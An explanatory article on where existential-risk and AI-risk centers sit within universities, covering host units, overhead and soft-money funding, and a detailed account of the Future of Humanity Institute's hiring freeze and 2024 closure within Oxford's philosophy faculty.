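# Where existential-risk and AI-risk centers sit inside universities: single faculties and cross-university bodies

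## How universities are divided and what a research center depends on

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Since the mid-2000s, a few universities have housed centers that study it. Many of these centers, and some newer ones, also work on risks from artificial intelligence and on AI governance, which means studying and making the rules, standards and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI. Because the subject spans several disciplines, a center may want philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and biologists to work together, but universities mostly hire, pay and promote people by discipline.

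Some existential-risk and AI-risk centers are faculty institutes, placed inside one faculty or department. The Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, was in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Others sit under an umbrella body, a unit that funds or houses work from several disciplines, such as the Oxford Martin School or Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. A university center is rarely a separate legal entity, and without that status it cannot sign employment contracts, hold a bank account or award degrees. It depends on an administrative home, or host, the unit that employs its staff, holds its accounts and is responsible for its compliance with university rules. The unit named at the top of the center's website may not be its host.

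### The layers of a university

The lowest layer of a university is the department or faculty, which teaches and researches one subject or a family of related ones. The University of Oxford's *Organisational structure* groups its departments, faculties and research centres into four divisions: Humanities; Social Sciences; Medical Sciences; and Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences. Each division has a full-time head, who sits on the university's Council, and a board to which the faculty boards and departmental committees report. According to the university, the divisions make day-to-day decisions on finance and planning. Central offices run research services, personnel, finance and buildings for the whole university. The 44 colleges and halls are outside this structure, as legally independent institutions with their own endowments and governing bodies.

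A small center has reason to care who sits on its divisional board, because it may not have a seat of its own. The University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002*, which the university last amended in May 2026, define the boards. The Humanities Board consists mainly of the head of the division and the chairs and deputy chairs of the faculty boards. The Social Sciences Board includes the heads of 14 units, including the Oxford Internet Institute, which has its own seat because it is a multidisciplinary institute with the standing of a department. An institute inside a faculty depends on the faculty's chair to represent it, unless the board co-opts someone from the institute as one of up to four extra members.

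At Oxford, a unit becomes a department when a divisional board recognizes it as one. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 30 of 2002* (2002), each department has a head and a committee that advises the head on the annual estimates, rooms and resources, and junior academic appointments. Only faculty members and fairly senior staff with more than three years' service may sit on that committee, so a new center full of recent arrivals would have hardly anyone eligible.

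Cambridge has six Schools where Oxford has four divisions. The university describes each School's Council as a coordinating body of representatives from the School's faculties and other institutions, which ranks their requests before the General Board considers them. Under its statutes, the university decides by ordinance which faculties, departments "and other institutions" go into each School, so a School can also include cross-disciplinary units. For example, according to notes to the university's *Chest income and expenditure*, a central committee moved the funds of Cambridge Zero, the university's climate initiative, from a centrally administered budget to the School of the Physical Sciences in 2024–25, with an extra £0.52 million.

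American universities usually group departments into schools or colleges, each led by a dean who reports to a provost. Centers that span disciplines often report to a senior research officer instead of a dean.

### What a host can grant or refuse

A center needs its host, or someone above the host, to approve its posts, renew its contracts, accept its grants, open its accounts, give it rooms, admit its research students and let it continue. Different levels of the university hold these powers, and the lowest level holds more of them than an outsider might expect.

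*Responsibilities of Heads of Department*, a November 2023 document from the University of Oxford's science division, lists a head's formal powers, which include offering employment to research staff, signing their letters of appointment, and dismissing them during probation. The appointment and reappointment of academic staff, however, need approval from the division's board. Existential-risk centers have mostly employed researchers on fixed terms, and these researchers generally need the head's signature for their first contract and each renewal.

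Decisions about money involve more people. At Oxford, the head of department reviews and approves applications for research funding before they leave the department. The University of Cambridge's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025) allow the head of a department or similar institution to accept gifts of up to £100,000. Only the Vice-Chancellor may accept more. The limit is cumulative, so a donor who gives £60,000 and later another £60,000 to the same department has exceeded it. A university committee examines the source of any gift of £4 million or more, and of smaller gifts likely to attract public interest.

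After a university accepts money, someone has to open an account before a center can spend it. The University of Cambridge's *Donations for Research* describes the procedure for gifts above £50,000 that donors have earmarked for specific research. The development office and the receiving department fill in a form together, and the central research office then sets the gift up on the grants system, with lighter budget controls than an ordinary grant has. A center's director can take part in all of these steps without having the final say in any of them.

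A head of department allots rooms within the department, while the division oversees space across its departments. The University of Oxford's *2026 27 budget key assumptions* (2026) mentions yearly charges for space and services that the central university passes down to the divisions. These charges give a head of department some reason to ask what a visiting institute contributes in return. Research students at Oxford must be admitted by both a department and a college. An institute without its own degree programs has to recruit doctoral students through its host's program or persuade another department to take them.

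Of the powers a host has over a center, closure has the least visible procedure. Oxford's divisional boards periodically review the units beneath them. They also consider any proposal to reorganize those units and make what the University of Oxford's regulations call a "detailed and balanced recommendation to Council" on it. That protection covers departments and faculties, but a center inside one of them can end without any comparable proposal if the host stops signing contracts and the staff leave as their terms run out.

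### Soft money and established posts

Soft money means time-limited grants and gifts that pay salaries. An established post, by contrast, is a lasting academic position on the university's own budget, usually with teaching duties. At Cambridge, a proposal for a new post starts with the faculty board or head of department and then goes to the School. An established post also needs approval from a central resource committee. A new professorship must also go to the Regent House, the large assembly of academics and senior staff that governs the university, where objections can force a ballot. This process is slow, but once approved, a post no longer depends on one funder or one head of department.

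Soft-money posts can be created quickly, but they are also easy to lose. The University of Cambridge gives the example of a donor who wants to fund a three-year post but pays in yearly instalments. The department can wait to recruit until it has all the money, guarantee the missing instalments itself, or offer the researcher one-year contracts, renewed as each payment arrives. Under the last option, the researcher has only a twelve-month job, although the donor believes there is a three-year post, and the host can decide each year whether to continue the arrangement.

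An endowment, a sum that the university invests so it can spend the returns, removes some of this insecurity. But it costs far more per post, and most centers in this field have run on grants and gifts.

### Overhead, and who pays it

Every researcher uses buildings, health and safety staff, a payroll office, a library and a computer network that no single project pays for. "Overhead" means both the cost of these shared resources and the charge on a grant or gift that is meant to cover it.

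British universities calculate the cost of research grants by adding shared costs in proportion to researchers' time. For a full-time researcher, they add one full yearly sum for buildings and another for administration and services. Each funder's rules determine how much it pays. According to the University of Cambridge's finance pages, research councils, the main public grant-makers, pay 80% of the total, while charities often pay only direct costs. Cambridge has a simpler rule for gifts, adding an Indirect Cost Charge of 30% to salaries paid from donation accounts. Many donors dislike this charge, and under the university's fundraising procedures, heads should expect resistance and explain why the costs are unavoidable.

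Suppose, as an invented example, that a donor gives £1 million for research on existential risk and insists that £950,000 go to salaries, leaving £50,000 for overhead. The example assumes that each researcher costs £70,000 a year to employ, which is within the University of Oxford's (2026) range of £63,105 to £74,994 for grade 8, a fairly senior postdoctoral level. The 30% charge is Cambridge's published rule, so the example combines an Oxford salary with a Cambridge overhead. *Funding assurance programme* (2025), from the national research funder UKRI, gives the lower and upper quartiles of full-cost rates at British universities. For 2025–26, these are £57,503 and £68,839 per researcher for indirect costs, and £7,328 and £11,707 for office buildings.

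| Item | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | £950,000 | Illustrative |
| Overhead the donor allows | £50,000 | Illustrative |
| Researcher-years at £70,000 each | 13.6 | Illustrative salary |
| Overhead at 30% of salaries | £285,000 | Cambridge rule |
| Gap under the 30% rule | £235,000 | £285,000 less £50,000 |
| Overhead at full-cost rates | £880,000 to £1,093,000 | UKRI quartile rates × 13.6 years |
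| Gap at full cost | £830,000 to £1,043,000 | Full-cost overhead less £50,000 |

The £1 million gift pays for four or five people for three years. Under the university's own flat charge, it leaves £235,000 unpaid. At full cost, the unpaid amount is roughly as large as the gift. If the donor let the university take the 30% charge out of the gift, about £769,000 would remain for salaries, enough for 11 researcher-years.

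The full-cost figure is an average, so it can overstate the added cost of a few new people. If five philosophers move into empty offices and use a library that is already open, the university does not have to spend another £65,000 a year on each of them. Over a longer period the average is a better guide, because a university that keeps adding people eventually needs more offices and payroll staff. The true burden of one gift probably lies between nothing and the full-cost gap, and the 30% charge is a rough administrative compromise within that range.

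Someone still has to pay the £235,000. One option is for the department to pay it from its reserves or from its share of the overhead on other people's grants. Under the University of Cambridge's 2019 *Briefing note*, departments receive 20% of the overhead recovered on most grants and the central university receives 80%. Since August 2025 the university has also taken a 5% levy on the departments' share.

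The department can instead ask for an exemption, in which case the cost falls on the Chest, Cambridge's central fund. The university discourages this on its finance pages, where it warns that uncharged overhead on services to charities amounts to a subsidy from limited Chest income. The Chest ran a deficit of £56.4 million in 2024–25, and the university budgeted for another of £39.7 million in 2025–26. The gap on this one hypothetical gift would equal about 0.8% of the £29.2 million that the School of Arts and Humanities is due to receive from the Chest in 2026–27.

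A government charity support fund pays universities extra when they win eligible research money from charities that do not cover overhead. UKRI's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* show £26.1 million for Cambridge, and UKRI's tables for Oxford show £37.3 million. Not every gift qualifies, and Cambridge credits only 6% of this income to its departments and institutes. A head of department who takes in a center funded by gifts may therefore bear a visible cost while most of the compensating income goes elsewhere in the university.

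Such a center can still be worth hosting. Gifts that the research office records as research income count toward the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment used to allocate public research money to universities, and a well-known institute attracts students and attention. But whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks is a matter of judgment, and a new head of department may disagree with the last one, or the same head may change their mind in a bad year.

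Redundancy is a less obvious cost. UKRI's *Indirect costs* tells universities to count redundancy payments as part of overhead, so a full-cost grant contributes something toward them. If a gift pays only salaries, the employer bears the redundancy risk alone.

American universities also charge overhead, often at high rates that they negotiate with the federal government. The University of Colorado agreed on a rate of 57.5% of most direct costs for on-campus research (Harrop, 2025, *New Indirect Cost (Facilities and Administrative - F&A) Rates*). That base is wider than Cambridge's, which includes only salaries.

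### Funder, brand and employer

Many centers would fit both in a faculty and under an umbrella body. For example, a team of six might work on AI governance with a grant from a private foundation. An umbrella body adds some start-up money, lists the team among its programs and lets it use the umbrella body's name. The website presents the team as an interdisciplinary institute, but the department of politics employs all six people because the team's director already has a post there.

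Paying for a center, naming it and employing its staff are separate decisions made by different offices, and university rules help to keep them apart. Under Cambridge's procedures, a donor may say what a gift is for but may not control appointments to academic posts, and money that comes with such control does not count as a donation. A university committee must separately approve putting a donor's name on a post or program. The standard acceptance letter can include a clause that lets the university remove the name if the donor falls into public controversy, and the staff would remain university employees if that happened.

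In its early years, the Future of Humanity Institute belonged to both the Oxford Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy, and much of its money came from outside the university. It was partly an umbrella center and partly a faculty institute. For most practical purposes, the unit that matters is the employer, because an umbrella body that neither signs the contracts nor holds the accounts can ask a host to change a decision but cannot overrule it. Some umbrella bodies do both, which makes them full administrative homes. They still answer to another body, usually a division, a School or a central office, which can withhold approval just as a faculty can.

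### Three measures of a placement

Protection from administrative conflict is a center's ability to keep working while it disagrees with a university office. Disagreements over how fast to hire, who may raise money from whom, or whether the paperwork was in order are ordinary, but the damage they do varies. Evidence of how well a center is protected comes from events such as a hiring freeze, a refused gift or lapsed contracts, and from whether anyone with authority intervened on the center's side. A sympathetic umbrella director helps little unless the director has a power that the host lacks. A sympathetic head of department may help a great deal, but heads change every few years.

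Budget control is the power to decide when and on what a center spends its money. A center may have £1 million in a donation account and still be unable to hire because nobody has signed the letter of appointment. A smaller center whose director may recruit within an agreed budget has more control. Donors can easily miss this difference because the accounts they receive show what the center spent but not how many months it spent waiting.

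Interdisciplinary reach is the ability to hire, supervise students and collaborate outside the host's own discipline. Oxford's divisional boards must draw up their five-year plans "bearing in mind the particular needs of small units and interdisciplinary activities". The requirement is weak, but it suggests that someone foresaw the difficulty of working across disciplines. A center's reach shows in its staff's training, its students' degrees and its co-authors' departments. Offering careers across disciplines is harder. A philosophy faculty can fairly easily employ a computer scientist on temporary funding, but it is unlikely to offer that person an established post, and a researcher with no prospect of one has a good reason to leave.

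A placement can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A faculty that shares a center's interests may defend it but have no way to admit its computer science students. An umbrella body may bring together researchers from six disciplines while six departments control their contracts.

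## The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy

For 19 years Oxford's philosophy faculty employed the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute and held its accounts. The institute's funding came from outside the faculty, at first mostly through the Oxford Martin School and later from a large American grant-maker. In 2020 the institute lost permission to hire and to raise funds, and in April 2024 it closed. Nearly all the public evidence on how this happened comes from people who worked there, as the university has published only a few sentences about it.

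### Martin School money and philosophy contracts

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned writer on the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes how Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher with a postdoctoral fellowship in the faculty, heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and made a case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift, which came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, paid for an institute of a few people for three years.

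Philosophy did the hiring. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and one of Bostrom's first recruits, had a job interview in one of the faculty's rooms and explained some neuroscience to the faculty staff on the other side of the table. As Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls, some early recruits had to produce work that made sense to the outside faculty members on the appointment panels. That document is the institute's final report, and Sandberg warns readers that it is neither unbiased nor complete. It gives these sums for the main funders:

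| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, program on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, for the same program | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Other private donors | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
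| Open Philanthropy | from 2018 | up to £13.3 million |

Sandberg says that from 2005 to 2016 the institute got 60% of its funding from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which roughly agrees with the sums. But these figures leave out some research grants that the same report mentions, including one for a European Union project on human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, and $1.8 million that the institute's researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. With these included, the Martin School's share was probably nearer to half, though it was still the largest single funder.

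Sandberg's complaints about the early years are mostly about money. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The work for Amlin, on the risk insurers run when they all rely on the same catastrophe models, was useful but not a natural fit. As far as Sandberg knows, it was also the first collaboration with industry in the history of Oxford philosophy, so the faculty's administrators had no precedent to follow.

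### A grant that depended on hiring

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that exceeds human abilities, became a bestseller in 2014, and donors took more interest in the institute. The most important donor was Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million more in 2018. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), this was the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received. The Martin School's funding for the institute had ended in 2015.

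The terms of the 2018 award gave the faculty unusual influence over it. The donors committed £6 million at the start and earmarked the rest for recruitment. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives the maximum as £13,428,434 over three years, with the uncommitted part conditional on successful hiring. The institute could not hire anyone without its host, so a delayed appointment in the faculty could also delay funding. The maximum averaged about £4.5 million a year, roughly what all the earlier funders in the table had given in total over a decade.

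Sandberg writes that "a large part" of the grant remained unspent but gives no figure. Sandberg attributes this first to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and then to its hiring freezes. Open Philanthropy's page, last updated in January 2021, shows $12,250,810 committed by then. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is £9.4 million, which would leave about £4 million of the maximum not yet committed. Nobody has published how much of the £9.4 million the institute spent.

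Even so, the institute grew fast. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, with desks in every usable corner of its offices. It had set up a biosecurity team and a program on AI governance, which became its largest group. In 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave young researchers two years to explore. That year it also began funding doctoral students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine, zoology and other subjects. This got around one limit of being in a philosophy faculty, because the students belonged to other departments and the institute only had to fund them and invite them in.

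### Working through the faculty

The best-known complaint concerns one small grant. The funder had already awarded it and the university had accepted it, but the institute still could not use the money until it reached an account inside the philosophy faculty. Getting it there took 308 emails from Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had first come to the institute as a volunteer doing office chores. Colleagues jokingly made 308 emails a unit of work called "the Oxford". Assuming five minutes per email, that is about 26 hours, or more than three working days. This is a single case, and paperwork is most burdensome for small grants because they require as much of it as large ones.

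Hiring was a more serious problem for an institute that wanted people from many fields. Sandberg reports that senior appointments of people whose discipline belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". Bostrom told Ough that the faculty and the institute had different outlooks. In his caricature, a philosophy faculty has someone to teach ancient philosophy, and when that person retires in 40 years it looks for another. The institute wanted to change its research topics every few years and hire accordingly. A former member of the team also told Ough that the institute had once lost a recruit because the faculty was slow.

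There was at least one partial exception, Allan Dafoe, who joined in 2017 to start the AI governance program. According to GovAI, he was an associate professor in the international politics of AI at Oxford when the program became a center in 2018. Many younger researchers from outside philosophy also came on soft money, and Ough writes that non-philosophers came to far outnumber the philosophers. But the ordinary hiring route favored people with a conventional record, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. According to Sandberg, this requirement in practice kept the institute from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups.

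The most serious example came during the pandemic. In early 2020 researchers at the institute started a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 for officials in several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, with a second wave in mind, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen. Ough does not say which office raised the difficulty, so it may not have been the philosophy faculty. Universities have ordinary reasons to be careful about paying outside contractors from a gift, but Kulveit concluded that academic grant processing was too slow for a crisis and might be too slow for other risks the institute studied.

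The faculty and the institute also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute had done well by the faculty's standard in its first 20 months, when a handful of people produced 40 journal papers. Unrestricted money later let staff write reports, advise governments and publish in less traditional ways. The institute was growing while putting less weight on journal papers, so it would not have looked like an obvious success to the faculty.

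Institute staff also broke minor university rules by using Gmail instead of Outlook and traveling without filing risk assessments. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024), Ough adds that the institute bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it. The monthly charges went to the faculty, which was not pleased. Because the faculty is responsible for its units' compliance with university rules, each lapse made work for someone outside the institute.

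### The freeze and the closure

Ough dates the freeze to late 2020. The Future of Humanity Institute could not hire staff, take on research scholars or raise money, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. Ough writes that the university imposed the freeze, while Sandberg and the institute's closing statement attribute it to the faculty. If the faculty acted alone, the humanities division or the vice-chancellor could presumably have intervened, but neither did so with lasting effect over the next three years.

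The institute's own employment policy made the freeze more damaging. It hired people for two or three years and extended roughly 30% of first contracts. Sandberg defends this policy by saying that firing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual people. If all 40 staff held such first contracts, with end dates spread evenly, 13 to 20 contracts would end each year, and at the usual rate of extension 9 to 14 people would leave. In a normal year new recruits would replace them, but under a freeze the institute could lose about half its staff in two years without dismissing anyone.

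Lead researchers left, and so did most of the younger cohort. The institute did not lack money. *Future of Humanity Institute*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million over two years for the research scholars, and that its grants to the institute had passed $20 million by July 2022. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and much of the institute's support came from people in it.) Yet a former employee who arrived in October 2021, apparently among the last people to join, recalled that the scholars program had more or less stopped. Tanya Singh, who ran operations and at times worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of the hours. By the time she left, headcount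 had fallen back to its 2017 level. The institute also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

Two scandals followed. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been planning very large gifts to causes close to the institute's, and some of its staff had spent part of that summer traveling to and from the Bahamas, where the planning took place. Then in January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, with an apology. The email made a racist claim about intelligence and used a racial slur, and a critic had found it and seemed about to release it. The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation and barred him from contact with colleagues. Staff asked the university about their future, but it would discuss the institute only with its suspended director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it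 did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about returning a computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford's procedure for reorganizing departments did not protect the institute. Once the institute could not recruit, it shrank without further action, and the faculty could then end it by not signing new contracts for the remaining staff.

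### Attempts to get out

Senior staff looked for alternatives through most of this period. One was to split the director's job, with Bostrom in charge of research and a chief executive managing the institute and its dealings with the university. This would have kept the faculty as host and addressed a complaint that some of Bostrom's own staff shared. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter, which Ough has read. It praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put personal research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom called it well-meaning and said that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

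Other plans would have given the institute a new host. Staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which would have taken the institute out of both the faculty and its division while keeping it in Oxford. They also held talks with Physics about a transfer, which would have put the institute in a different division with scientists as its managers. Ough reports that staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer, but offers no evidence beyond the suspicion. Physics might have had reason enough to hesitate, because the institute had a long record of administrative trouble and few physicists. The institute could also have left Oxford altogether, but its staff were reluctant to give up the connection.

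The institute also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to suggest to the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. Donor requests about how a university governs its units are always delicate, since universities try to keep donors out of such decisions. This request also showed the faculty that the institute was complaining about it to the vice-chancellor.

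A separate charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, offered a way to support the work without going through university accounts. According to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*, it was incorporated in March 2020 and joined the public register that November. Its purposes included supporting the institute and other projects on humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom chaired the trustees. The others were Singh, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Nick Beckstead, who had handled the 2018 grant for Open Philanthropy. The foundation was incorporated some months before the date Ough gives for the freeze, so staff were interested in an outside channel before they formally needed one. This proves little by itself, because many university centers have a supporting charity.

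The foundation never became a substitute for the faculty. Charity Commission records show that it took in £270,351 in the year to March 2022 and spent £72,821, about what one fairly senior researcher costs Oxford in a year. Its later accounts are overdue. The former employee who joined in 2021 never heard it mentioned at work. Open Philanthropy's grant page shows that it recommended $400,000 for the institute's administrative and operating costs and sent the money through a different charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Outside charities could pay for various kinds of help, but the researchers remained university employees and their contracts still expired.

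The AI governance team, by then the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the only group to leave as a working organization. It left in 2021 and relaunched as an independent nonprofit that October. According to Sandberg, it wanted to escape restrictions from the philosophy faculty's administration. The center's own leaders said the trigger was that Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the university would not allow a dual appointment. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, their announcement, adds that most of the center's members were already at other universities, companies and think tanks. These accounts are compatible, and the leaders had reason not to criticize the faculty publicly, since they still needed the university's approval for some of their plans. Still, the announcement suggests that the faculty's restrictions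 were not the only reason for the departure.

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at the institute, became acting director of the new nonprofit, which still worked from the same building. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn continued to support it. But the move changed who employed the center's staff, so it could now recruit without a faculty's approval, and it did. GovAI's report for 2025 describes groups of trainees in London and Washington and plans for a larger Washington office. Interest in AI governance rose enormously in those years, which would have helped the center anywhere, but inside the faculty it would still have been under the freeze.

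### Competing explanations

Former staff disagree about why the faculty and the institute fell out, and the order of events is stronger evidence against some explanations than their accounts are.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A new faculty chair takes over; the institute wins its largest grant |
| 2019 | Staff list administrative trouble among the threats to the institute |
| Late 2020 | Freeze on hiring and fundraising |
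| August 2021 | Cotton-Barratt resigns |
| October 2021 | The AI governance center relaunches outside the university |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses |
| January 2023 | Bostrom's old email becomes public |
| August 2023 | The university's investigation ends in Bostrom's favor |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew contracts |
| April 2024 | The institute closes |

The freeze began about two years before Bostrom's email and the FTX affair, so neither can explain it, though many outsiders assumed that one or the other had caused the institute to close. A commenter in the forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* had advised on a review of the institute's place in Oxford before the email came out, and called relations at that stage "already highly dysfunctional". The scandals could still have affected the decision on contracts, which came within months of the investigation. The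 institute had lost allies because of them, and the suspension had left it without a director for more than half a year. Bostrom asked whether the email had played a part and reports that the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted this, but an employer would have had good reason to say no whether or not it was true.

The pandemic doesn't explain why the freeze lasted, though it fits the freeze's start date better, since many universities stopped hiring in 2020. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty and with some of the same funders, was recruiting again while the Future of Humanity Institute still could not.

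Sandberg writes of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Bostrom called the situation intolerable. Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed for the 2024 article believed that the freezes were meant to throttle the institute. Several said that relations had worsened when Chris Timpson became faculty chair in 2018. Timpson, the person best placed to give the faculty's reasons, declined to comment to Ough. An academic from a different department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to think much of the institute, but that impression is weak evidence about motive.

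A shortage of administrators explains the faculty's limits on hiring more easily than its ban on fundraising, because new money might have paid for more administrators and Open Philanthropy was willing to fund administration. The ban could still have an innocent explanation. The institute already had more money than it could spend, and each new gift would have given the faculty more contracts and accounts to manage, perhaps without covering the overhead. The change of chair in 2018 does not settle the matter, because the largest grant arrived that same year and any new chair would have faced an institute about to multiply its demands on the faculty office.

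Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the institute for four years from 2011 and later led a similar center at Cambridge, objected after the closure that the institute's friends were telling a one-sided story. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the institute constantly suffered for being uncooperative over administrative matters that had little or no bearing on its intellectual independence, and mismanagement of the relationship with Oxford was probably the largest single cause of the closure.

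The evidence for this is a story from 2011. When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, colleagues regarded the head of administration in philosophy as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they tried to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him and arranged monthly meetings to go through the institute's plans. Nearly all of the plans turned out to be possible, though sometimes the institute had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had been making a great deal of extra work for the administrator. Afterward he often worked late to help the institute meet deadlines, and he once came in on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

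Flynn, who spent three and a half years on the same kind of work, divides the blame differently. Flynn credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to keep the institute alive through careful handling of the faculty, and thinks Ó hÉigeartaigh's view deserves weight even against Flynn's own experience. But Flynn also wrote that Oxford slowly killed the institute, in a years-long struggle that did serious harm to the operations staff's health and family life. Flynn compared the job to standing between two belt grinders, one bigger than the other, which suggests that both sides were at fault, but one much more than the other.

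The two of them are partly describing different periods. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings worked for a small institute with a few contracts to discuss, but Ó hÉigeartaigh allows that later frictions may have been too entrenched for such meetings to resolve. Sandberg blames the faculty for the institute's closure but agrees with much of the criticism of the institute. The final report admits that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. Cotton-Barratt made the same point in a letter from inside the institute while it still existed. This much is probably true, since people on both sides of the argument concede it. But the institute had survived being careless about procedure since at least 2011, so carelessness alone cannot explain why the freeze came in 2020.

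The institute's growth explains the date better. Between the mid-2000s and 2019 it grew from a director and three researchers to about 40 people, and most of the increase in its budget came after 2017. Ough says it had become larger than the faculty that housed it, but gives no headcount for the faculty, so the comparison depends on whom one counts. Either way, the institute's turnover clearly burdened the faculty office. Its people came and went every two or three years, whereas a lecturer in ancient philosophy might need one appointment in a career. With 40 people on three-year terms, the office would handle around 13 endings or renewals a year, plus recruitment, visas, visitors and grants. Sandberg accepts that the institute's informal structure did not scale as it grew.

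Growth would also have made the other problems worse. Failing to file risk assessments is a nuisance when four people do it but becomes a compliance problem with 40, and a chair who disliked the institute would have had much more to object to. Staff saw the trouble before the freeze. In a 2019 exercise, they listed things that might destroy the institute, and many named some form of administrative resistance. The veteran who described the list to Ough remembered that it included the hiring freeze. Either some limits on hiring came before late 2020, as Sandberg's reference to several "freezes" also suggests, or the veteran has the year wrong. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were multiplying.

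The university's published reason is much vaguer. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it had decided to close the institute after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's contribution to the field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. According to Bostrom, the university said privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

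That reason would have been convincing in 2020. Sandberg, the institute's own historian, gives limited administrative capacity as the first cause of the unspent grant. By 2024 the reason was less convincing, because only a small group was left to manage. Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a new laboratory on AI and human flourishing in the same faculty, so philosophy could evidently make room for a project it wanted. But a small institute can still be a lot of work for its host. At its height, this one employed its own administrators, who did much of the work of dealing with the university and found it very hard on them personally. They had left by 2024, and the institute could not replace them under the freeze.

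## Other institutes in the same Oxford faculty

Oxford's philosophy faculty has been the administrative home of at least three other institutes that rely largely on outside funding. If the faculty alone explained the freeze at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the others should have faced something similar.

The closest comparison is the Global Priorities Institute, which opened in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It studied how people and institutions can do the most good with limited resources, and much of its work concerned existential risk, the ethics of the distant future and AI. The other two institutes are the Uehiro Oxford Institute and the Institute for Ethics in AI.

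### Same host, funder and building

The philosophy faculty employed the staff of both FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. Both institutes won large grants from Open Philanthropy in 2018, and Nick Beckstead handled both grants. Effective Ventures (2022), the charity that ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, listed both institutes in its accounts as affiliates with a similar mission. Open Philanthropy also recommended $776,271 for an office that the two institutes would share with the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Forethought Foundation, a research group in the effective altruism movement. By 2021 the Global Priorities Institute was advertising jobs at Trajan House, on the edge of the city center, where FHI's staff also worked after the pandemic.

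These similarities help test whether hostility to effective altruism explains FHI's troubles. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university seemed to hold a grudge against the movement. But the Global Priorities Institute was at least as openly tied to effective altruism as FHI was. Longlisted candidates for an economics job there had to answer questions by video for 20 minutes about their interest in effective altruism and global priorities research. If the faculty had wanted to keep the movement out, it could easily have singled out this institute.

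### Economists on philosophy contracts

FHI had found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, a Global Priorities Institute job description from about 2019, shows a partial solution. The philosophy faculty would employ the economist for four years, and the Department of Economics, which is in a different division, would provide an associate membership and a desk in its building. Shortlisted candidates might also have to present their research to the department.

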